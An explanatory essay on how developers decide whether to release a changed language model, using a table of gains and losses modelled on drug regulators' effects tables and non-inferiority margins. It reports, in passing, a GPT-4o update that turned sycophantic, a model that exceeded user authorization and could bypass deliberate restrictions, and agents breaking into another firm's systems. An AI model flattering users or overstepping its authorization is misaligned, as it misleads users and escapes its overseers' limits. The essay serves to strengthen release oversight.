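# Deciding whether to release a model change from one table of gains and losses

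## The decision and the table behind it

Companies keep changing their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after launch. Engineers train a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety rules), put a filter in front of it, or find a way to run it on less hardware. GPT-4o went through five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A change that improves one thing often makes others worse. A model that resists more jailbreaks may also refuse more ordinary questions or do worse at mathematics, and someone has to decide whether to release it anyway.

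The evidence for that decision often fits in a one-page table. Each row is a test, and the columns give the score of the incumbent (the model now in use), the score of the candidate (the changed model its makers propose to release), and the difference between them. Some rows hold efficacy metrics, which measure what the engineers set out to improve, and the rest hold side-effect metrics, which measure what they did not want to harm. Medicines regulators use a similar layout, called the effects table, to weigh new drugs.

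### Kinds of change

Fine-tuning changes the model most deeply. Engineers continue its training on new examples, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, including refusals of requests for things like bomb-making instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

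A change can also be tiny. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a safety "patch" of 50 artificial tokens that goes before every input and leaves the weights unchanged. On Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, it adds 0.003% to the number of parameters. Arif and colleagues were still right to measure fluency as well as toxicity and bias, because the patch affects every answer the model gives.

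Other changes don't alter the model itself. The developer can edit the system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation, and the edit can go live within hours. The developer can also add or change a classifier, a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Users interact with the model and the classifier together, so the candidate for release is the combination of the two.

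Other changes are meant to make the model cheaper to serve. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. For both, the efficacy metric is cost or speed, and any change in the model's abilities is a side effect.

A single release can also combine several changes. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. Each adjustment in its April 2025 GPT-4o update had looked beneficial, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them needlessly. The scores in the candidate's column therefore have to come from tests of the combined update.

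### The possible decisions, and who takes them

The developer can release the candidate to everyone, release it only to some users or under extra restrictions, hold it back, or, if it is already out, roll back to the incumbent. Limited releases include tiered access and staged deployment, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among its members' tools, and OpenAI's A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the candidate while the others stay on the incumbent.

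OpenAI has recently made several of these decisions. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI attached stronger safeguards to the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. It also rolled back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It finished the rollout on a Friday, edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the model's worst behaviour, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A developer that has published its weights cannot roll back a release this way, because it cannot recall the copies.

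Who prepares the evidence depends on the risk. For an ordinary ChatGPT update, OpenAI described four kinds of evidence in 2025: automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions by experienced model designers, safety evaluations, and the A/B test. Failing some of the safety evaluations stopped the launch, whatever the other results. A row in the table with that power is a blocking row. These blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, but after the rollback it promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch too. In its account, OpenAI did not name the people who made the final decision.

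The review is more formal for capabilities that could cause mass harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. After reviewing the safeguards, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or call for stronger safeguards or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision, overseen by a board committee. If a model is below the framework's High threshold, versions fine-tuned, distilled or quantized from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. Most of the changes described above would therefore go through the everyday review.

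These arrangements are changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its agents had broken into another firm's systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind this work in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model may move from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. It still mentions the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, but with the looser wording that they "may" review and oversee the findings.

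### Why gains and losses come together

Part of the reason is mechanical. A model's abilities share the same weights, so training for one can shift the others. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, work this out for safety training on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each training step moves the weights along a gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the error on some objective. Call the safety gradient g_s, the reasoning gradient g_r and the step size η. To a first approximation, the safety part of one step costs this much reasoning performance:

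cost ≈ −η (g_s · g_r)

When the reasoning gradient g_r and the safety gradient g_s conflict, their dot product is negative and the safety step harms reasoning. The remedy is to remove the part of g_s that points against g_r. For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), their dot product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). This correction prevents the harm to reasoning, but the safety step shrinks from a length of 2.24 to 2. It also protects only the reasoning tasks used to compute g_r, so abilities missing from that training data can still decline.

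A classifier produces the same pattern without any change to the weights. If its developer lowers the score at which it blocks a request, it stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless questions, which is called over-refusal. Monitoring can also require more compute. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Sometimes the same behaviour helps one goal and hurts the other. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks than earlier models, but did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within what the user had authorized. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off in a statement reported by CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An agent that keeps working past obstacles is more useful, but it is also more likely to bypass a restriction that someone set deliberately.

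### The alignment tax

The idea that making a model safer makes it less capable is older than chatbots. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand manipulated pictures. In language models, this loss is usually called the alignment tax or safety tax. OpenAI used the term "alignment tax" in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI removed much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training.

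Two definitions of the tax treat improvements differently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score before safety training minus the score after. Sun and colleagues use the same difference but set it to zero when the score rises. If a benchmark score falls from 70 to 68, the tax is 2 under both definitions. If it rises from 70 to 72, the tax is −2 under the first and 0 under the second. A release table should keep the sign, because setting negative values to zero hides improvements.

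The survey defines the tax as something safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" impose. The experiments in *Safety Tax* (2025) fit that view, because training a model to reason made it less safe, and the safety training that repaired the damage weakened its reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes instead that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that a loss is inevitable. Results from 2026 favour the second view, though less strongly than it appears from the headline figures.

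*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added a training stage between a model's first training on raw text and its later tuning as an assistant. The stage mixed safety prompts with general tasks, all in one format. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the model's internal activity as it answered, steering that activity away from patterns that had accompanied unsafe outputs, without changing the model's weights.

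| Work and model | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | successful attacks 30.4% → 8.4% | average score 29.8 → 58.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | successful attacks 34.1% → 6.6% | average score 47.6 → 73.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | successful attacks 25.4% → 4.9% | average score 70.3 → 77.1 |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | unsafe outputs down 40.8% | 97.7% of accuracy kept |

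Both columns improve in the first three rows. But training started from a raw model that had not been trained as an assistant, and the added stage taught general tasks as well as safety. The smallest model's score nearly doubles, and much of that gain comes from the general material. So the result shows that safety and ability can rise together under one training recipe. Release decisions usually involve adding safety training to a finished product, and these rows don't measure how much ability the product would lose.

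The last row comes closer to that situation, and it shows a small loss. That row also has the best trade-off among the three models that Li and colleagues steered. The 97.7% is an average over three benchmarks. If all three began at the same accuracy, the missing 2.3% could come from a loss of almost 7% on one and none on the others.

Two further papers report little or no loss of capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which moves part of the safety work into the first stage of training, describes the effect on general capabilities as marginal. Sun and colleagues claim that their gradient correction preserves general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The loss varies with the method, the model and the choice of tests, so a developer cannot rely on any of these figures and has to measure its own candidate.

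### How sure a score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking them, and its score is usually a proportion. A model that gets 240 of 300 items right scores 0.80, or 80%. Another 300 items of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For a proportion p measured on n independent items it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

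which here comes to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, or from 75.5% to 84.5% in the example. If the testers repeated the test many times with new items each time, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such items.

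That interval is two-sided and splits the 5% risk of error equally between its ends. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at one end. The lower one-sided bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the score, so in the example we can say with 95% confidence that the model's true score is at least 76.2%. Side effects usually call for a one-sided bound, because the approvers want to know how bad a loss could be, and a larger gain than expected is not a reason to refuse a release.

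The example has 300 items because Zhao and colleagues used up to that many from each benchmark. Their averages for general ability cover seven benchmarks, which reduces the standard error of each average to about one point. The rise from 70.3 to 77.1 is therefore far too large to be sampling error. The score in a single row is much less precise. If a candidate scores 78% on one 300-item benchmark where the incumbent scored 80%, the drop is smaller than the standard error of either score.

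### What the table shows and what it leaves out

A single table is useful because it shows the loss beside the gain. If OpenAI's approvers had seen only GPT-6.1 Astra's results on persistence, they would have seen an improvement. The table also showed that the model had become worse at staying within authorization, so they had to decide whether the gain justified the loss. When separate teams get separate reports, each can easily approve its own half.

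A table cannot show a harm that nobody measured. When OpenAI launched its April 2025 update, the automated tests generally looked good and the A/B test was favourable, but none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A row can also measure the wrong part of the output. Li and colleagues scored the written-out reasoning and the final answers of 15 reasoning models, and in every model the reasoning was, on average, more harmful than the answers. Some models worked through dangerous details in their reasoning and then refused. If a table's only safety row scores final answers, it counts each of those refusals as a success.

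## Choosing the rows and columns

The people who choose the rows decide which harms the approvers will see. Medicines regulators have worked on this choice since about 2010, and medical researchers have run randomized trials on whether readers can find the key facts in a summary table. Much of what they learned also applies to releasing a model.

### The effects table

The European Medicines Agency assesses new drugs for the European Union. In 2010 and 2011, staff from one of its projects spent a day at each of five national agencies, helping assessors weigh a drug then under review. They reported in *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2011) that agreeing on the rows was the slow part. The assessment files mentioned many effects, not all of which mattered to the decision. Definitions were scattered across several documents, and the group had to search the web for some measurement scales.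 None of the files summarized the effects side by side.

The next report from the European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) proposed such a summary, the effects table, and made it part of a procedure called PrOACT-URL. The name comes from the procedure's eight headings, which the report divides into 12 steps.

| Heading | For a medicine | Counterpart for a model change |
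|---|---|---|
| Problem | describe the drug, the disease and who decides | describe the change, its purpose and who decides |
| Objectives | choose and define the favourable and unfavourable effects | choose and define the efficacy and side-effect metrics |
| Alternatives | list the options, such as doses, a placebo or restricted use | list the incumbent, the candidate and any limited release |
| Consequences | fill in the effects table | fill in the release table |
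| Trade-offs | judge the balance of good and bad effects | judge whether the gain is worth the losses |
| Uncertainty | ask how doubts about the data alter that balance | ask how sampling error and weak tests alter it |
| Risk tolerance | decide how much risk suits this drug, given the need for it | decide how much risk suits this model and its users |
| Linked decisions | compare with past decisions and consider the precedent | compare with earlier releases |

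Assessors define the effects under the second heading and enter the data under the fourth. The "risk tolerance" in the seventh heading is a general attitude to risk, whereas the tolerance for a single row is the largest loss the approvers will accept on it.

The table should include only effects that appreciably change the balance of benefits and risks. This can be hard to judge at first, so assessors following the Agency's report may start with too many rows and later ignore those that make no difference. But a model developer has to remove unneeded rows before the tests run, because someone who removes rows after seeing the scores can remove the losses.

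The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) published a version of the table for vandetanib, a drug for inoperable thyroid cancer. The Agency labelled the example hypothetical but based it on the public assessment report for the drug. It has seven columns: the name of the effect, a short description, the unit, the result on placebo, the result on the drug, the uncertainties, and references. These are the names, units and results:

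| Effect | Unit | Placebo | Vandetanib |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Favourable* | | | |
| Progression-free survival, hazard ratio | none | 1 | 0.46 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.69) |
| Progression-free survival, median | months | 19.3 | 30.5 |
| Tumour response | % | 13 | 45 |
| *Unfavourable* | | | |
| Severe diarrhoea | % | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Severe heart-rhythm events | % | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| Severe infections | % | 36.4 | 49.8 |

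Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The hazard ratio of 0.46 means that, at any given moment, the rate of progression or death among patients on the drug was a bit less than half the rate among patients on placebo.

The other three columns help the reader judge how far to trust these numbers and what to do about them. The "description" column defines severe diarrhoea as at least seven more stools a day than before treatment, incontinence, or a threat to life. Under "uncertainties", the assessors noted that the drug had not significantly lengthened patients' lives overall, perhaps because it was too early to tell. They also noted that the trial's follow-up was short for a drug meant for long-term use, so more heart problems might appear. The "references" column points to the full evidence and to possible precautions, such as restricting the drug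 to patients with aggressive, symptomatic disease. A release table could use the same column to link a loss to a limited release.

The 2012 version also had columns for the best and worst realistic values. The European Medicines Agency pointed out that a change of 3 points means more on a 10-point scale than on a 100-point scale. The range also matters for model benchmarks. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25%, so a score of 40% is only 15 points above guessing. The later version dropped these two columns, but a developer can put the range in the description.

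### What the pilots found

The first pilot ran from January to May 2013 and covered nine drugs. Assessors completed every table on time with little help, and their feedback was positive on average. They wanted to compile the table early in the assessment and include it in the main benefit-risk discussion.

The pilot continued in a wider form until May 2014. Kouroumalis (2017), in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*, gives the questionnaire scores on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants rated the table 1.1 for clarity and 1.0 for helpfulness, but only 0.4 for avoiding oversimplification. Some complained of extra work, and others worried that readers would focus on the table and miss other evidence. They also noted that each assessor could choose which effects and trials to include. The Agency has nevertheless included the table in its assessment reports since early 2015.

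One common fault was double counting. In one of Kouroumalis's examples, a table for an arthritis drug had separate rows for lasting remission (28.9% of patients on the drug, 15.0% on the comparison treatment) and lasting low disease activity (43.8% and 28.6%). Every patient in remission also meets the looser standard for low activity. The drug's advantage is 13.9 points in the first row and 15.2 in the second, so the second row adds only 1.3 points of new benefit, though it looks like another large gain. Another table listed survival among the favourable effects and deaths among the unfavourable ones.

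Model tables can also count the same problem twice. When a model refuses a harmless instruction, the refusal lowers its instruction-following score and raises its over-refusal score. Before treating these as separate losses, the developer should check how many of the instruction-following failures were refusals.

### Whether readers find the key facts

The pilot questionnaires recorded assessors' opinions of the table, which are a poor guide to whether people read it correctly. Better evidence comes from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, each gathering the studies on one medical question. Many of these reviews contain a "summary of findings" table with one row per outcome, much like an effects table.

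*Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports two small randomized trials. In the first, 72 people at a workshop received the same review with or without the table. Of those with the table, 68% agreed that important results were easy to find, compared with 40% of those without it. But when the researchers asked them to work out the risk for treated patients, many got it wrong. The table had expressed that risk only as a difference, such as "9 fewer per 1,000".

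The researchers replaced the difference with the treated patients' own risk and tested the new table on 33 Cochrane staff, this time marking their answers. Of the people given the table, 93% correctly stated the risk without treatment, compared with 44% of those not given it. For the risk with treatment, the figures were 87% and 11%. The table also cut the average time to find a key result from 4 minutes to 1.5 for one question and from 2.8 to 1.3 for another. The effects are very large, but only 15 people had the table, and all the participants worked with systematic reviews.

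A larger trial tested a table that put the difference back. In *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1*, Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016) randomized 290 users of systematic reviews to the existing table or a new format. The new format gave both groups' risks, the difference between them, and a column headed "what happens" that stated each result and its certainty in a short sentence. The researchers decided in advance that the new format could do up to 10 percentage points worse on a question and still pass, and it passed on all seven.

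The new format did far better on two questions. When the researchers asked how many fewer young children would have diarrhoea with the treatment, 98% of readers with the difference column answered correctly, against 35% without it. When asked to choose the statement that best described the results on adverse events, 88% were right with the new format and 26% with the old. In both cases, readers of the new format could copy the answer from the table, while readers of the old one had to work it out. But the first gap probably exaggerates the benefit of the difference column. On a very similar question about older children, 88% were right even without the column, so the wording or the answer options may also have mattered.

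The two groups of researchers have compatible results, although they seem to disagree about using differences. Readers struggled when a difference replaced one of the two scores, and did well when they had both scores and the difference. A release table should therefore include all three.

Summary tables did not help readers in every trial. Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*, tested 65 health professionals at a workshop in Kenya. Each person received reviews on three topics, each in a different format. They answered 70.0% of questions correctly with the review alone and 60.8% with a summary table added. The adjusted odds of a correct answer were 0.59 times as high with the table (95% interval 0.32 to 1.07), so the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.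 Many participants lacked the background the table assumes. Half could not interpret a risk ratio, and 29% had never read a systematic review.

Sharp, Baki and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, found five randomized trials of summaries of various kinds, including these last two. Three reported better understanding with newer formats.

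Two studies without a comparison group show where readers go wrong. Vitlov, Bralić and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Expert, Clinician, and Health Care User Interactions*, gave four tables to 40 experts, 40 doctors and 40 members of the public. About nine in ten answers were right on the two simplest tables, where each answer was in a single cell. In the most complex table, 34% of people got the hardest question wrong, and the experts struggled too. The software showed only one cell at a time, which made comparisons harder than they would be on paper.

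In *Tool to assess recognition and understanding of elements in Summary of Findings*, Matas, Tokalić and colleagues (2023) used the same software to test 121 medical students. Only 36% correctly named the outcome that had improved most, and 38% drew a correct recommendation from the table. The students opened the cells for the first three outcomes most often and rarely or never opened the cells on quality of life.

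This matters for release tables because developers tend to put the intended gain at the top and the side effects underneath. Putting the rows that can block a release first is safer, so that a tired reader sees them. None of these studies tested people who approve AI models, but I see no reason to expect them to read tables much better than experts in medical evidence do.

### Rows for a model

The efficacy metrics need at least three rows. One is for the tests engineers used during development. They run these after each training attempt and keep the version that scores best, so the final score is partly a result of selecting for those particular items.

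A held-out test, which nobody used during development, belongs in the next row. For jailbreaks, it should include kinds of attack that the engineers did not train against, because resisting new wordings of familiar attacks shows only that the model has learned more than the exact prompts.

Both of those are fixed tests, but an attacker can try anything. The third row is for an open-ended audit, in which people or another model talk freely with the candidate and look for failures that no test covers. The auditors should spend the same time on the incumbent, ideally without knowing which model is which. Otherwise the candidate may look worse only because they searched it harder. The row can give the number of serious failures found in each model and describe the worst one in a sentence.

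A table of percentages can also include a row that rests on judgement. The European Medicines Agency describes how its staff suggested a row for a drug's potential to cause serious adverse events, although the drug had not yet caused any.

The first side-effect rows should cover the general abilities users rely on, such as coding, mathematics and following instructions. Each ability needs its own row, because an average can hide a large loss in one of them. Some tests should also cover tasks that were not in the new training data.

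The table for any safety change should have a row for over-refusal. The test for it should mix ordinary requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model can do well on the first kind and badly on the second, so large tests should report the two results separately.

Other safety behaviours belong in the table even when the change has nothing to do with them. One is sycophancy, which was missing from OpenAI's review of its GPT-4o update. Others are deception, invented facts and, for models that act on a user's behalf, exceeding what the user authorized.

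The rows for speed and cost come last. Fine-tuning does not make a model larger, but it can make the answers longer, which takes more time and computing power. A classifier adds to the cost of every request. For quantization or distillation, speed and cost belong higher up, with the efficacy rows.

### Columns for a model

After the name and description of each metric come seven columns.

- **Number of items.** A change of one item moves a 200-item score by half a point and a 2,000-item score by a twentieth of a point.
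- **Incumbent.** This score has to come from a fresh run with the same items, settings and marking as the candidate's. A figure from an old report may differ for reasons unrelated to the change.
- **Candidate.** The tests have to run on the exact version proposed for release.
- **Difference.** This is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, in percentage points.
- **Interval.** This gives the range of true differences that fits the data.
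- **Tolerance.** The approvers write in the largest loss they will accept before they see the results.
- **Verdict.** A few words give the outcome of comparing the interval with the tolerance.

The vandetanib table has no columns for a tolerance or a verdict. The Agency's assessors instead judge the drug as a whole in the text around the table. Release decisions are far more frequent, and writing down a tolerance makes it harder to excuse a loss afterwards. A verdict in words also helps the reader in roughly the same way as the "what happens" column in the trial by Carrasco-Labra and colleagues.

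The description should also make clear whether higher or lower is better. Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues (2010), in *User Testing and Stakeholder Feedback Contributed to the Development*, found that readers of early summary tables were often confused about what the different numbers referred to. Labeling a row "jailbreak success, lower is better" instead of "Safety: 8%" avoids the same confusion.

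### An invented example

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes its chatbot to resist jailbreaks. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Metric | Better | Items | Incumbent | Candidate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success, development prompts | lower | 400 | 20.0% | 8.0% | −12.0 |
| Jailbreak success, held-out prompts | lower | 200 | 22.0% | 15.0% | −7.0 |
| Instruction-following | higher | 500 | 84.0% | 81.6% | −2.4 |
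| Coding | higher | 1,000 | 62.0% | 61.5% | −0.5 |
| Over-refusal | lower | 2,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | +0.5 |

A real table would also need the audit, the other safety behaviours, speed and cost. The interval, tolerance and verdict columns are still missing, so nobody can yet say whether the candidate passes.

Converting the percentages back into counts helps. Successful jailbreaks fall from 80 to 32 on the development prompts and from 44 to 30 on the held-out ones. The candidate follows 12 fewer instructions, solves 5 fewer coding problems and refuses 10 more harmless requests. These are net changes, so the candidate may, for example, have failed 25 coding problems that the incumbent solved and solved 20 that the incumbent failed.

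### Three ways to state a gain

The difference column uses percentage points, which are the simplest measure. A relative change instead divides the difference by the incumbent's score. The share of the remaining gap closed divides it by the distance between the incumbent and a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (candidate − incumbent) / (perfect score − incumbent)

For jailbreak success, a perfect score is 0%, so the share on the development prompts is (8 − 20) / (0 − 20), or 60%. A negative share means the gap has widened.

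| Metric | Points | Relative change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success, development | −12.0 | −60% | 60% closed |
| Jailbreak success, held-out | −7.0 | −32% | 32% closed |
| Instruction-following | −2.4 | −2.9% | 15% wider |
| Coding | −0.5 | −0.8% | 1.3% wider |
| Over-refusal | +0.5 | +50% | 50% wider |

Coding and over-refusal both got worse by half a point. As a relative change, one loss looks trivial and the other alarming.

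Another weakness of relative change is that it depends on whether the developer counts successes or failures. When the share of jailbreaks that succeed falls from 20% to 8%, a relative fall of 60%, the share that the model resists rises from 80% to 92%, a relative gain of only 15%. Both figures describe the same 400 prompts. Similarly, when wrongful refusals rise from 1.0% to 1.5% of harmless requests, a relative rise of 50%, the share that the model answers falls from 99.0% to 98.5%, a relative loss of 0.5%. A supporter of the release could truthfully report that successful jailbreaks fell by 60% and answers to harmless requests fell by 0.5%, while an opponent could truthfully report that resistance rose by 15% and wrongful refusals rose by 50%.

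Percentage points and the share of the gap don't have this problem, except that the points change sign. But the share of the gap becomes unstable near a perfect score. For example, ten more refusals in 2,000 requests are enough to widen the over-refusal gap by half. Using the share of the gap also assumes that a perfect score is possible, which is false if some test items have wrong answer keys.

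The vandetanib table shows why readers need both scores. Severe heart-rhythm events rose by 12.4 points and severe infections by 13.4, so the two harms look similar in points. But the heart problems became more than 13 times as common, while the infections became about 1.4 times as common. Vitlov and colleagues recommend giving absolute and relative effects together. A release table should give both scores and the difference in points. If the developer adds a relative figure for the gain, it should add the same kind of figure for the losses.

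### Averaging several gains

A developer with several efficacy rows may want to combine them into a single headline figure. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the gains divided by their number, and the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n gains. The choice hardly matters for gap shares of 60% and 32%, which have an arithmetic mean of 46% and a geometric mean of 44%.

The choice of mean matters a great deal when one row fails to improve. Suppose jailbreak success on the held-out prompts had stayed at 22.0%. The arithmetic mean of 60% and 0% is 30%, which still looks like a respectable gain. The geometric mean is √(0.60 × 0), or zero. Some people will prefer the harsher result, since a defence that fails on new attacks may be worth little. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to chance here. If the candidate had resisted one more held-out prompt, the gain in that row would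 have been 2.3% and the geometric mean would have been 12%.

The geometric mean doesn't work when a row gets worse. One negative gain and one positive gain multiply to a negative number, which has no real square root. Two negative gains multiply to a positive number, so losses of 20% and 30% would average to a "gain" of 24%.

Developers can avoid negative numbers by averaging the ratios of the candidate's attack rate to the incumbent's. But the geometric mean then gives the more flattering answer instead of the less flattering one. If the development ratio is 0.40 and the held-out ratio is 1.00, meaning no improvement, the arithmetic mean is 0.70, a 30% reduction, while the geometric mean is 0.63, a 37% reduction. If the candidate stopped every attack in one row, that row's ratio would be zero and the geometric mean would show a 100% reduction, even if the other row had not improved. A headline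 "geometric mean improvement" therefore means little unless the developer also says what it averaged.

Averaging the two jailbreak rows defeats the purpose of having a held-out test. In the example, the candidate closed 60% of the gap on prompts its engineers had worked with and 32% on prompts they had not. The 32% figure is the better guide to how the candidate will handle new attacks, and the 46% average overstates how well it will do.

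## Setting the pass marks before the results are in

The table in the example still has no tolerances, and anyone who fills them in after seeing the scores can choose the verdict. The candidate scored 2.4 points lower than the incumbent on instruction-following. A supporter of the release could argue for a tolerance of 3 points and an opponent for 2, and both numbers would sound reasonable. So suppose the company's approvers set the tolerances a week before the tests ran.

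### What to freeze

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a procedure for replacing a model only when the evidence shows that no slice (a defined part of the test data, such as one language) has become unacceptably worse. Before the deciding test, the developer freezes the candidate and sets the slices, scoring, tolerances and error budget (the accepted chance of releasing a candidate whose true loss exceeds a tolerance). Both models then answer the same held-out items. If the candidate fails, the current model stays in use, and a repaired candidate needs new test items unless the developer wrote down a valid plan for repeated testing beforehand.

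A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows why that last rule is needed, even though it sounds harsh. They created 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, with a true loss of 2.05 points against a tolerance of 2, and tested each on 2,048 items. Each had only a small chance of passing by luck, but a developer who tested all 100 and released one that passed would have released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error budget among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The developer can also fix the order of testing in advance and stop at the first failure, in which case each candidate gets the full 5% error budget. Someone who keeps repairing a model and retesting it on the same items also gets repeated chances to pass by luck, usually without counting them.

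A developer can just as easily change the scoring rules after seeing the results. Suppose that 8 of the candidate's 92 failures on instruction-following were refusals, and that the incumbent refused nothing. If the developer then decides that a refusal doesn't count as an attempt, the candidate's score becomes 408 out of 492, or 82.9%, and the loss shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.1. If another model marks the answers, its version and instructions also need to be fixed in advance.

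Someone will also find faulty test items once the results are in, so the developer can write the rule for removing them in advance. A person who cannot see which model failed an item should judge whether it is faulty, and a faulty item should be removed from both models' scores.

### Where a tolerance comes from

Harm to users is the most direct basis for a pass mark. On the over-refusal row, one point means 10,000 extra refusals for every million harmless requests, and people who deal with customers can say whether that is acceptable. The harm from losing a point of instruction-following is harder to judge because it depends on how the model is used. Someone chatting can repeat a request that the model got wrong, but a company that feeds the model's output straight into other software may not notice the error until something breaks. The approvers should work out what a point means in practice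 before they discuss how many points to allow.

Random variation in scores limits how small a tolerance can usefully be. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, two sets of answers from the same weights can get different scores. A developer can measure this variation by running the same tests on the current model several times. If its coding score varies by 1.5 points between runs, a tolerance of 1 point will reject many candidates that are no worse.

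Zhang and colleagues had a related problem when they tried their procedure on a small public dataset of digits. The procedure kept the incumbent model in every run, even after further training raised average accuracy, because there was too little data to show that the losses were within tolerance. Still, the noise floor only shows what a test can detect. If users can accept a loss of only 1 point, the developer needs more items or repeated runs, because loosening the tolerance would only hide the problem.

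### Keeping part of an earlier gain

A third basis comes from drug regulation. When a good treatment exists for a serious disease, it is usually unethical to give trial patients a placebo. The maker of a new drug instead tries to show that it is not much worse than the existing one. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2016) explains how to decide what counts as "much worse".

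The method uses two margins. M1 is the entire effect that the existing drug is assumed to have over a placebo, estimated from past trials. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. If the new drug must keep a given share of the effect,

M2 = (1 − share to keep) × M1

The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, which its maker compared with an older drug, streptokinase. In the pooled placebo trials, streptokinase had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval that started at 2.1. The FDA set M1 at 2.1 points, the cautious end of the interval. It judged on clinical grounds that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase that large in the death rate, and the FDA approved reteplase.

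In the invented example, the previous release had a measured gain of 9 points on instruction-following, with a 95% interval from 6 to 12. The approvers count this gain in the same cautious way, using the low end of the interval, 6 points. They want to keep half of it, so they set the tolerance at 0.5 × 6, or 3 points. If they had used half of the measured gain, the tolerance would have been 4.5 points, and a loss that large would leave only a quarter of the gain if the true gain was 6.

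M2 can never be larger than M1, however unimportant a loss may seem to the people judging it. A larger margin could result in approving a drug that does nothing, or releasing a model that is worse on that row than the version before the current one.

The calculation also assumes that the old effect still holds, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. Streptokinase might do less good in patients who now also receive other treatments, and researchers cannot check this in a trial without a placebo group. A model developer can check more easily because the test puts no patients at risk. It can run the version before last on today's test and measure the 6-point gain again.

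Running the version before last also checks whether the test can detect a loss. Sloppy methods tend to make an ordinary trial of whether a drug works fail, but the FDA warns that they can let a bad drug pass a trial meant to show that two drugs are similar, because they blur the difference between the two. Broken test items can hide a difference between models in the same way. If half the instruction-following items have useless marking rules, a true loss of 4 points will show up as about 2. If the version before last scores no worse than the incumbent on a test, that test can't be trusted to show when a new change loses the incumbent's gain.

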